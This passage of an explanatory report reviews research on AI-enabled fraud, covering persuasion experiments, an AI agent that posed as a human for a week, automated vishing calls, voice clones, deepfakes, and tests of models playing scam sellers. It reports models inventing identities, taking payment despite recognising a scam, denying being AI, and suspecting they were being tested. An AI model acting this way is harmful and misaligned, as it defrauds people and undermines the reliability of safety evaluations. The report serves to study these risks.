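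This doesn't mean that the false claims persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likely reason for the trade-off is that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of accurate ones and adds false ones.

Costello and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of plainly false claims in its case for a conspiracy theory fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its ability to debunk the theories hardly changed. The subject matter probably explains the difference. A model can make an honest case for either side of a British policy question, but 91% of the conspiracy theories in the study were false, so a model restricted to the truth had few arguments for them.

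As with the conspiracy theories, there is no honest argument for sending money to a fake investment platform. A rule against false claims would therefore make a scammer's AI much less persuasive, but the scammer writes its instructions and has no reason to include such a rule.

Targets can't be relied on to notice the false claims either. In the expert comparison, participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The quiz takers who stopped trusting Claude had an advantage, since they sometimes already knew the right answer.

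### From a changed opinion to a payment

A fraudster needs someone to act, and a change of opinion is a poor guide to whether they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. With so few, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but the second experiment also found little sign of one.

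The explanation based on facts also did not hold for signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue had the largest effect on opinions but the smallest on signatures, at 16 points. A model free to combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals and a series of small commitments, had an effect of 24 points on signatures. This makes the speed test less reassuring, because it measured only opinions. An AI that has to write at human length may lose little of its ability to get people to act.

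Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Scam operations already look for receptive people and drop sceptics early, so their targets probably resemble the existing supporters.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, included an experiment closer to a financial scam. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Some participants thought they were trying out an investment platform, and the model promoted one of two invented funds. They could then stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. People who had talked to the model were more likely to stake the bonus than people who had read a set of one-sided information cards.

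In parallel tests about public policy and health supplements, the model had no significant effect on whether people gave up money. The bet in the finance test was also quite attractive, since the researchers told participants that their stake could double, stay the same or halve. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made it no better at getting people to invest than telling it only which fund to promote. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change in belief, though the researchers did not vary those tactics one at a time.

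Persuasion can substantially change small purchases too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose one of five books. The share who picked a sponsored one ranged from 22% to 61% across the experiment's five conditions, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

All of these decisions involved small stakes. In the donation and investment tests, people risked at most a few pounds of a bonus the researchers had just offered them, whereas a victim of romance-baiting may hand over their savings. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could get real people to do that, and tests in which one model tries to get money out of another don't measure how a person would respond.

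In some frauds, the scammer doesn't have to persuade the victim to pay, because the victim already intends to. Marta owed the timber merchant £18,400, so she only had to believe that the bank details had changed, and that depended on who she thought Daniel was. Persuasion experiments are therefore a better guide to fake investments, where the scammer has to make the victim want to pay, than to invoice fraud.

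Critics of the persuasion studies also point out that participants are paid to stay. Those in the expert comparison earned about £12 an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a 14-minute political argument unpaid. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their full fee, but stayed for seven on average. Still, they had chosen to take part in a survey, while a stranger's first message has to compete for attention with everything else on a person's phone.

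This objection applies less to fraud than to political campaigning. A campaign needs to reach a large share of voters, while a fraudster can send thousands of cheap messages and talk only to the people who answer. Low interest reduces the number of victims per thousand messages, but it doesn't protect those who reply. Fading effects also matter less to a fraudster, because the victim only has to stay convinced until the transfer goes through.

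### False identities and the Reddit experiment

Fraudsters also lie about who they are, which these experiments mostly leave out. In the expert comparison, participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the quiz takers knew it could be either. Hiding the AI may not help an attacker much on its own, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Attackers probably gain more by using somebody else's reputation, as Daniel did with the timber merchant's, but none of these studies measured that.

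One experiment used invented identities on people who did not know they were taking part. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. For about four months from November 2024, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

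The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented, that their rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the accounts had exploited made-up trauma. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

The result is also hard to interpret. The researchers did not randomly assign users to human or AI commenters, so the human rate came from whoever happened to reply, including people who wrote a single line. Users of this forum have asked strangers to change their minds, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta. The team also said they read every comment before posting it, which puts the system at the approval level of automation. The experiment is still evidence that AI under a false identity can compete with human commenters for the attention of unpaid users in a real forum, but it doesn't reliably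 measure how much the false identities helped.

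## Trust built over days of messaging

The persuasion experiments each took place in a single sitting, whereas the fraud on Marta took two weeks and romance-baiting can take months. Fraudsters use that time to get the victim to like and trust the persona, so that the victim agrees when the request comes. Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI agent can earn that trust. For a week, volunteers texted both an agent and a human operator, believing that both were people.

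### A week with two partners

The researchers recruited volunteers from the lead author's university community and its networks. Thirty-two people began the main experiment and 22 finished it. Those 22 came from 12 countries, and most had a degree. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and their partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. Participants had to text each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. The rules barred calls, voice notes and pictures.

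Every participant dealt with both partners, so the researchers could compare two ratings from the same person. This design cancels out the tendency of trusting people to give higher ratings than wary people.

The human operators also came from the university. They had six hours of training over two days and did the texting as part of their regular work. The agent and the operators used similar personas and followed week-long plans that the researchers based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. Each posed as someone of the opposite sex to the participant but kept the conversation platonic.

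The agent's plan began with light talk about food, work and childhood. On the fourth day, the agent claimed to be ill to draw sympathy. On the fifth, it mentioned that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to install and review that app. The operators also made their request on the seventh day but recommended a puzzle game. Both apps were harmless.

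### How the agent passed for a person

An ordinary chatbot replies instantly, in long and tidy paragraphs, and never writes first. To hide these traits, the researchers built software around two models, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries. The software split replies into short messages, added small typing errors and waited before sending. After a long silence, it used a model to assess whether the participant might welcome a message, and if so the agent sent a casual one. The agent also went offline at night. Each morning, the software gave it the 20 most recent messages and a summary of every previous day, so it could refer back to what the participant had said.

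The agent made mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time, but participants readily accepted its apologies. Some briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much. The agent denied this, as the researchers had instructed, and nearly all of them believed it. Greenberg (2026) reports in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that only one participant worked out unaided that the agent was an AI.

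At the end, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since participants could now reinterpret oddities they had explained away during the week. The result also suggests that the clues were clear enough for people with a reason to look for them, but people who think they are making a friend seldom have such a reason.

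### Trust and compliance

In an exit survey, participants rated both partners on a five-point scale by answering questions adapted from published trust questionnaires. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if participants trusted both partners equally.

| Measure | What participants rated | p-value for the agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the partner | 0.004 |
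| Connection | Whether the chats left them feeling connected, positive and less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Whether they trusted the partner and felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall | The average of these scores | 0.007 |

Greenberg reports that the average overall score was 3.78 for the agent and 3.31 for the operators. The results for emotional trust and overall trust remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the higher chance of a false positive across five tests. The agent's lead was less certain on reliability, which may matter more to someone deciding whether to hand over money.

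The agent also got more people to do what it asked than the operator did. Of the 22 participants, 46% (about ten people) installed the app the agent suggested, and 18% (about four) installed the one the operator suggested.

### Why people preferred the agent

Participants mostly praised the agent's attention. One called it "a very good listener" and said it made them feel "heard and understood". Another described the conversations as "almost addictive". Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent and the rest to the operator. Gressel and colleagues think the agent did better because it came across as caring and kept looking for meaningful conversation.

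The experiment can't separate the effects of these qualities from those of the agent's other advantages, such as its notes on earlier days, because the researchers didn't vary them one at a time. Two other experiments help to separate these effects.

**Memory** seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. These participants knew that they were talking to an AI. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier sessions, much like Gressel's agent, while another group's started afresh each day. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and became more willing to act on its advice, but the group whose chatbot had summaries felt no closer to it than the other group.

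In the study's final task, participants believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more of its impossible suggestions than the others. They accepted somewhat more of its plausible ones (p = 0.027), but this comparison was exploratory and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. A fake investment has to look plausible, so this possible effect is worth testing again.

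**Talking about oneself** has better support. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students each exchanged answers to a series of questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, either from real students or from characters an AI had invented, so the partner couldn't remember or respond to anything the participant wrote. When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students. The AI's answers revealed more about the character's feelings and relationships, which seems to explain the difference. When the researchers labelled the partner as an AI, participants felt less close and wrote shorter answers.

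Kleinert and colleagues measured how close people felt but not whether they complied with requests, and they used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Their result still fits the week-long experiment, in which the agent talked about a made-up illness, family and bereavement. A false human identity probably helps an attacker more when building trust over days than in a policy debate, where labelling a message as AI-written made little difference.

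### From trust to compliance

Gressel and colleagues didn't ask anyone to install the app on the first day, so their experiment doesn't show how much the week of conversation contributed to the 46%. Some participants might have installed it as a small favour to any polite member of the study team.

A much larger experiment suggests that familiarity does little without a direct request. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday tasks. Over the first four weeks, users' trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For the next eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary),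 compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which a chatbot argued the case openly.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. About 40% of the people with a persuasive assistant never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage conversations about the economy. A scammer can raise investing at any time and eventually asks for money outright. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that casual mentions of investing in romance-baiting may do little by themselves. It did not test whether they make the later request more effective, because a separate chatbot, rather than the familiar assistant, made the open argument in the final survey.

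The best evidence on compliance outside a laboratory comes from a project that used AI to deceive scammers. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analysed 2,638 email conversations that a fraud-prevention system had started with known scammers. The system posed as a victim and tried to get details of the bank accounts the scammers used to collect money. Nearly half of the scammers replied, and those exchanges lasted 10.6 days on average. The scammers revealed an account in 30.9% of those exchanges when the AI's text went out unedited and in 34.0% when people could edit it, a difference that could be due to chance.

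Siadati and colleagues show that an AI can keep up a false identity by email for more than a week, even with professional scammers, and that human editing added little. But a person still checked every message before it went out, so this system was at the approval level of automation. The two versions also ran at different times, so the comparison was not randomised. And scammers want to give out account details because that is how they get paid, so this request was easier than most.

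### Faults that could reverse the result

The choice of human operators is the most serious weakness in the week-long experiment. Gressel and colleagues don't say how many there were, and if there were only a few, the result could depend on one or two who happened to be dull to talk to. The operators also had little to gain or lose by being liked. Greenberg's article describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but the paper describes university recruits with six hours of training.

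Better human operators could plausibly match the agent. In the debating experiments, coached champions had about twice the effect of ordinary crowd workers, and the agent's lead in trust in this study was only about half a point on a five-point scale. A real scammer has months of practice and, in a compound, may be beaten for missing a quota. The researchers accept that their operators probably did worse than a syndicate's would.

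But workers in scam compounds also have to divide their attention, sometimes among a hundred chats at once. The agent would therefore be more likely to lose its lead against a skilled scammer with a few wealthy targets than against an ordinary worker partway through a sixteen-hour shift.

The agent and the operators made different requests, and this difference could reverse the result for compliance. The agent asked for help with an app that its persona had worked on, which it had mentioned two days earlier. The operators recommended a game. People may find it harder to refuse a friend who wants feedback than to ignore a recommendation, whoever is asking. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could have avoided this by having the agent recommend the game to half of the participants and the operators recommend it to the other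 half. Without that swap, the difference in requests might explain the whole gap between 46% and 18%, although the trust scores would still favour the agent.

### Faults that make the result less certain

The study had 22 participants, so the compliance rates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 27% to 65% for the agent and 7% to 39% for the operators. The paper calls the difference significant but gives no test. If all four people who installed the operator's app also installed the agent's, a standard test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03. If fewer of them installed both, the p-value would be between 0.07 and 0.18, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that people trusted the agent more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were more likely to do what it asked.

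Nearly a third of those who enrolled dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. Some may have left because they disliked the agent. But the agent's lead in trust would disappear only if the ten who left would have rated the operator a full point higher than the agent on average. That difference is more than twice the observed gap and in the opposite direction.

The participants' situation probably raised compliance for both partners. They had signed up to get to know somebody online, and they knew that their partners were part of a university study. A person who gets a text from a wrong number has neither reason to trust the sender. The 46% figure therefore probably overestimates compliance among strangers, but this doesn't explain why the agent did better than the operators. The researchers argue that their educated participants were harder to deceive than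 typical victims, which would make the figure too low, but they didn't test this.

Participants also had to keep talking for the whole week, while a real target can stop replying. A University of British Columbia experiment suggests that this matters. In it, 296 new students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or keeping a short journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Afterwards, a third of the human group exchanged contact details, while very few people carried on with the chatbot (PsyPost, *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*). The human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly in person. The chatbot was also an AI companion, not an agent posing as a person, so the result may not carry over to a scam.

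The models are also old. The experiment took place in early 2025, and newer models can probably hold a more convincing conversation if their safeguards let them play the part.

None of this evidence covers the stage at which a victim loses large sums. Installing a free app requires almost nothing of a participant, and Gressel and colleagues don't treat their compliance rates as a forecast of financial losses. In a compound, a senior specialist usually takes over the conversation before the victim pays, and nobody has tested whether trust in an AI agent would survive that handover. The text-only rule also meant that participants couldn't ask the agent for a phone or video call, which is a common way to check identity.

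## Phone calls and live impersonation

A target who doubts somebody they know only from messages can ask for a phone call. Marta could have asked Daniel to ring her about the new bank details, though ringing the merchant on a number she already had would have been safer. Until recently, a fraudster needed a person to speak on every such call. Software can now hold the conversation by itself, and researchers and contestants have tested it on volunteers and on employees of real companies. Live video is less advanced. Most people who talked to a fully automated face noticed within seconds that it was fake, and swapping the face of a live caller still requires a person in front of the camera.

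### How a voice agent holds a call

A voice agent usually combines three programs. Speech recognition turns the target's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. This cycle repeats until the call ends. Before the call, the attacker gives the agent a phone number, a few facts about the target, a persona and a goal.

Each program takes time to run, while people usually answer each other within a fraction of a second. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an agent called ViKing from commercial services. It began speaking the first words of a reply while the model was writing the rest, but the average delay was still more than 2.1 seconds in a quarter of calls.

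The software also has to judge when the other person has finished speaking, because waiting too long leaves a noticeable silence and answering at the first pause interrupts them. ViKing often cut in while people were spelling out a password or a long number, and treated the partial answer as complete. Spelling caused trouble in only 45 of 720 calls, but attempts to get a password failed more often in those calls.

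### Using websites during the call

Some phone scams also require the caller to log in to the victim's account. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave a speech-capable version of GPT-4o tools for opening web pages, reading them, clicking and filling in forms. They played a gullible victim themselves and ran each of five scams five times on real websites. The actions, times and costs below cover successful runs only.

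| Scam | Successes in five runs | Actions | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 (60%) | 5 | 112 | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 (40%) | 4 | 77 | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 (40%) | 16 | 122 | $0.12 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 (20%) | 26 | 183 | $2.51 |
| Posing as a tax official to get a gift card | 1 (20%) | 13 | 86 | $0.17 |

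The agent succeeded in 9 of the 25 runs (36%). Its success rate ranged from 20% to 60% across the scams, but with five runs per scam, that is a difference between one success and three, which is too small to establish which scams are harder.

In the successful bank transfer, the agent asked for the username and password and logged in with six actions. It then asked for the security code the bank had sent the victim and needed 20 more actions, including several retries, to move the money. Such codes usually expire within minutes, so a thief has to use them while the victim is still on the line.

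For many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors. Errors that rarely matter in ordinary conversation can stop a login if they change one character of a password. The bank's complicated website caused other failures. Agents have become much better at using websites since 2024, so these success rates are probably too low for current models. The rates also don't measure persuasion, because the victim believed everything.

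### Automated calls to volunteers

To test persuasion, Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a sheet of public and confidential information. Each participant took three calls from ViKing in random order. Two were harmless, and one tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's login or social security number. Participants didn't know that the callers were AI or that one was an attacker.

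The researchers gave four groups of 60 people increasingly strong warnings. The two middle results in this table follow from the paper's breakdown of failed attacks.

| Instructions to participants | Disclosed confidential information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 (38%) |
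| The company has suffered phone attacks, and staff must protect its information | 20 (33%) |

Overall, 52% of participants disclosed something. An attack call cost about $0.39 on average, and the researchers calculate a cost of $0.50 to $1.16 per success, depending on the warning given.

The participants were giving away made-up details in a role that called for helpfulness, so real employees might disclose less. The researchers also didn't test human callers, so the experiment can't show whether ViKing did better or worse than a person would. A person might have been more persistent. Of the 116 participants who disclosed nothing, 48 put ViKing off, for example by suggesting an email or a colleague, and it hung up.

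After being told that the callers had been AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, as it may have done in the week-long texting experiment. But if their answers are accurate, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed something recognised the caller as AI at some point, though some may have done so only in a later call. This suggests that recognising an AI caller doesn't reliably stop people from answering its questions, perhaps because legitimate companies use automated callers too.

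Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded less often, and suggest this is because people had more time to become suspicious. A simpler explanation is that ViKing ended the call once it had the information, which would make successful calls shorter anyway.

### Automated calls to real companies

The hacker conference DEF CON holds an annual vishing contest in which teams ring real companies from a soundproof booth. They try to get employees to reveal details such as which antivirus software they use. *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks* (McKay, 2024) reports that the organisers don't tell the companies about the calls, either before or afterwards. The rules forbid asking for passwords or using fear.

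In 2024, an AI system lost a contest to the two experienced social engineers who run it, by 1,450 points to 1,500 (Carpenter, 2024, *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*). Each side had 22 minutes. The AI met 17 objectives and the humans 12, but the humans met the more valuable ones early. Carpenter helped build the AI system and works for a company that sells security training.

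One match isn't enough to show which side is better. Carpenter also reports that the employees had no idea they were talking to a machine. The organisers don't contact the employees afterwards, so Carpenter must be inferring this from how they sounded.

The following year, five teams entered a contest for bots in which no team member could speak during a call. *Vishing*, Wintermeyer's eyewitness report, describes replies that often took several seconds, bots that kept repeating a question and one that was insulting. One bot got an employee to open a web page, which in a real attack could have installed malware. In DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, the winning team describes what is probably the same call and gives its bot's response time as under 0.8 seconds.

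The jury also had human contestants pretend to be bots and announce that the call was automated. Wintermeyer reports that this worked surprisingly well and that many employees asked no critical questions. This fits the ViKing result, where people disclosed information to a caller many of them recognised as AI.

Neither DirectDefense's bots nor ViKing was automated from end to end. People supervised DirectDefense's bots by listening to them, and could switch between three of them from a control panel. ViKing ran each call without anyone directing it, but the researchers had chosen the participants and written the personas.

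### Cloned voices

Voice cloning software takes a short recording of someone and reads any text in their voice, which lets a caller sound like that person. If Marta knew the merchant's owner, a caller could use a clone of the owner's voice to confirm the new bank details.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played pairs of recordings to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners typically said yes about 80% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%. The listeners didn't know the speakers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a clone would fool a colleague or relative.

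Other tests measure whether people can tell that a voice is artificial. The same team ran one with another 300 people. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested clones on one group of 50 listeners and voices invented by software on another. The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected judgements from 1,768 players of an online game and covered 138 speech systems. Random guessing would score 50% in all these tests.

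| Test | Artificial voices recognised | Real voices recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, invented voices | 59% | 81% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 71% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems only | 61% | 64% |

Listeners in Lavan's study judged cloned voices to be human almost as often as real ones, but they more easily recognised invented voices as artificial. An attacker might therefore gain from cloning a real voice even if the target has never heard it.

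In a 2021 version of Müller and Choong's game, players recognised 73% of artificial voices and 73% of real ones. Accuracy on artificial voices has hardly changed since, but players now mistake real voices for fakes more often. This may be partly because the two versions used different collections of real voices.

Only one of these experiments used scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips to 22 people, who correctly classified 37.5% of them as human or AI. They mistook humans for AI and AI for humans. The clips used only two human speakers and two stock AI voices, so the result could depend heavily on how those two people read their scripts.

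Participants in these tests were listening for artificial voices, whereas Marta would be thinking about an invoice. The tests also used recordings, which leave out the pauses and interruptions of a live call. These may now reveal a voice agent more readily than the sound of its voice.

### Live video

A fully automated video caller adds a generated face to the voice agent. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) paired 200 people with such avatars for conversations averaging about 11 minutes. The researchers told the avatars to pass as human and did not tell participants that they would meet an AI. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had noticed within 10 seconds, and only 1% said they had never noticed.

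Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expressions. The avatars took 3.79 seconds to reply on average, compared with about a quarter of a second between people. Some got stuck in long goodbyes because they couldn't end the call, and two suddenly switched languages. The question implied that participants had noticed at some point, which may have encouraged early answers. Even so, these off-the-shelf avatars were far from passing as human.

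Recorded fakes fool people much more often than live ones, but an attacker can't use them to answer unexpected questions. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), they accepted 27% of manipulated clips as authentic.

A live face swap avoids that problem because a person does the talking while software replaces their face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes how an attacker can do this with one public photo and a consumer graphics card, then feed the altered video into the call as if it came from an ordinary camera. Each call still needs a person, but an operation that automates its text messages can hire people for the video calls.

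The best-known fraud of this kind cost a British engineering company $25 million, after an employee joined a video call with a fake chief financial officer. *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Müller and Choong, and Fang and colleagues all cite the case, but none of them establishes whether software generated the face during the call or the fraudsters played recordings. The case is evidence that deepfake video can help steal a large sum, but it is not a confirmed case of live generation, let alone of a call that no person directed.

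### Live advice for a human deceiver

Software can also advise a person who is deceiving somebody face to face. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with augmented-reality glasses, which display information over what the wearer sees. The system identified the person opposite through the glasses' camera, compiled a profile from their public social media and suggested what to say next. Sixty participants took turns as deceiver and target in 180 conversations.

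Afterwards, 93.3% said they would open a photo link from the other person, and 85% said they would answer a phone call. These are stated intentions, and the paper gives no matching figures for conversations without the system. Many people would probably answer a call from someone they had just had a pleasant chat with. The results on trust are also unclear, because the paper's text says 77% trusted the other person after the conversation, while its chart shows about 93%, up from 55% before.

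Participants rated their experience of assisted conversations much higher than that of unaided ones (4.73 versus 3.03 out of 5), although they may well have known which conversations were assisted. The system took 43 seconds on average to compile a profile, so the wearer had to wait before approaching. Each suggestion then took 2.8 seconds, but only one participant noticed unnatural timing. A delay that long is awkward on an automated call, but a human speaker can cover it with a gesture or let the other person keep talking.

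## Whether models will run a scam and how providers try to stop them

The agents that phoned volunteers, or befriended them over a week, depended on models that complied with the deception. A model that can run a scam may still refuse to, so an attacker who rents one from a company needs it to comply. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and then test whether they do. OpenAI reports that its recent models pass its standard test almost perfectly, so the test is no longer informative. But that test uses requests for forbidden content, such as hateful text or illicit advice, and a scammer may need only a friendly message about a delivery.

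### A delivery fee for free furniture

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models hosted on companies' servers play the seller in an advance-fee scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The models asked for $70, or for $35 now and $35 on delivery if the buyer hesitated. Squire gave the models plain instructions and did not try to get round their safeguards.

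The same model also played the buyer, using one of four personas. All four wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery, but they needed different kinds of reassurance. The last column excludes conversations in which the seller refused to continue or dropped its role to warn the buyer.

| Buyer | What the buyer needed before paying | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to send the money to | 89% |
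| Progressive | Also delivery within a day or two, on terms that didn't change | 87% |
| Cautious | Also something that lowered the risk, such as paying only half in advance | 92% |
| Guarded | Signs of a person who could be found again, such as a full name or phone number | 21% |

Each model held 30 conversations with each persona. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. The models differed widely, as shown in the table, which excludes five inconclusive conversations.

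| Seller (120 conversations each) | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer walked away | Buyer paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 13 | 104 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 26 | 92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 12 | 17 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 78 |
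| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the guarded buyer asked who the seller was, Sonnet, GPT and Opus nearly always gave way and agreed to payment on delivery. Nemotron and Qwen mostly held to their terms until the buyer left. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often made up a name or a phone number, and the buyer paid them in 19, 15 and 12 of 30 conversations, respectively. Kimi made up a phone number 16 times, and the buyer paid every time.

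That record was perfect partly because the buyer had been told that a phone number would be enough and had no way to ring it. A real buyer could have tried, and an American might have noticed that all 33 invented numbers came from a range reserved for fiction. The result shows that several models will invent an identity when a buyer asks for one, but not how many people would accept it.

### Suspecting a scam and taking the money

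Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the buyer never sees it. Squire searched this reasoning and the sellers' messages for signs that the seller had recognised a possible scam, and found them in 472 conversations. In 194 of these the seller refused or warned the buyer, in 136 it agreed to payment on delivery, and in 133 it carried on and the buyer paid.

Recognising the scam made sellers less likely to go through with it, but didn't reliably stop them. Among sellers that stayed in the conversation, the buyer paid 48% of the time when the seller had recognised the scam and 85% of the time when its readable reasoning showed no sign of recognising it. Sonnet recognised the scam in 105 conversations and still took the money in 65 of them. Running GPT at a higher reasoning setting didn't protect buyers either. In 30 extra conversations with the three easier buyers, every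 buyer paid.

The sellers that carried on tended to consider their own honesty but not the risk to the buyer. Sonnet decided the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had nothing to deliver. Opus described the half payment as protection for the buyer. Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes reasoned that the exchange was role-play.

Squire's count of 133 includes cases where a model only asked in passing whether this might be a scam, so it isn't a count of knowing thefts. The instructions never said that the furniture didn't exist, so the model acting as seller had to infer the fraud from the demand for advance payment and the order to discourage collection. An honest seller might have given similar instructions. The experiment therefore measures whether a model works out what somebody is using it for, and whether it acts on a suspicion. This is the right thing to measure,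 since a fraudster has no reason to explain the plan. A model that is unsure can also protect the buyer by accepting payment on delivery, which would barely inconvenience an honest seller.

Some of the caution may have come from models detecting the test. In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the seller's reasoning included a suspicion that the situation was staged. Opus accounted for 38 of these, so it might be less careful with a real buyer. In nine of the 38, its reasoning cited a payment address on a domain reserved for examples as a sign of staging.

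### Why refusal rates mislead

Kimi refused or warned the buyer 13 times and Opus 7 times, yet Kimi collected about four times as many payments. Opus protected most of its buyers by changing the terms of the sale, so a safety test that counted only refusals and warnings would wrongly rank Kimi as the safer model. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other party's money.

In four conversations, Muse explicitly warned the buyer but then went back to asking for money, and three of those buyers paid. One buyer, also played by Muse, dismissed the warning as a prompt injection (text planted to override a model's instructions), which a person would be unlikely to do.

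A model's unwillingness to deceive can also hide how persuasive it can be. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on fifteen models. In one, the model had to write a paragraph that would convince another model of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs that did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its low overall score reflected its unwillingness, so anyone who overcame that would have a very persuasive model.

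Whether a model will run a scam also depends on the situation, and Squire tested only one scam with one set of instructions. *DecepEval* (2026) compared nine leading models under neutral conditions and under ones that encouraged deception. Some models that rarely deceived under neutral conditions deceived much more often when encouraged, enough to reverse their rankings.

### MakeMePay and a larger simulation

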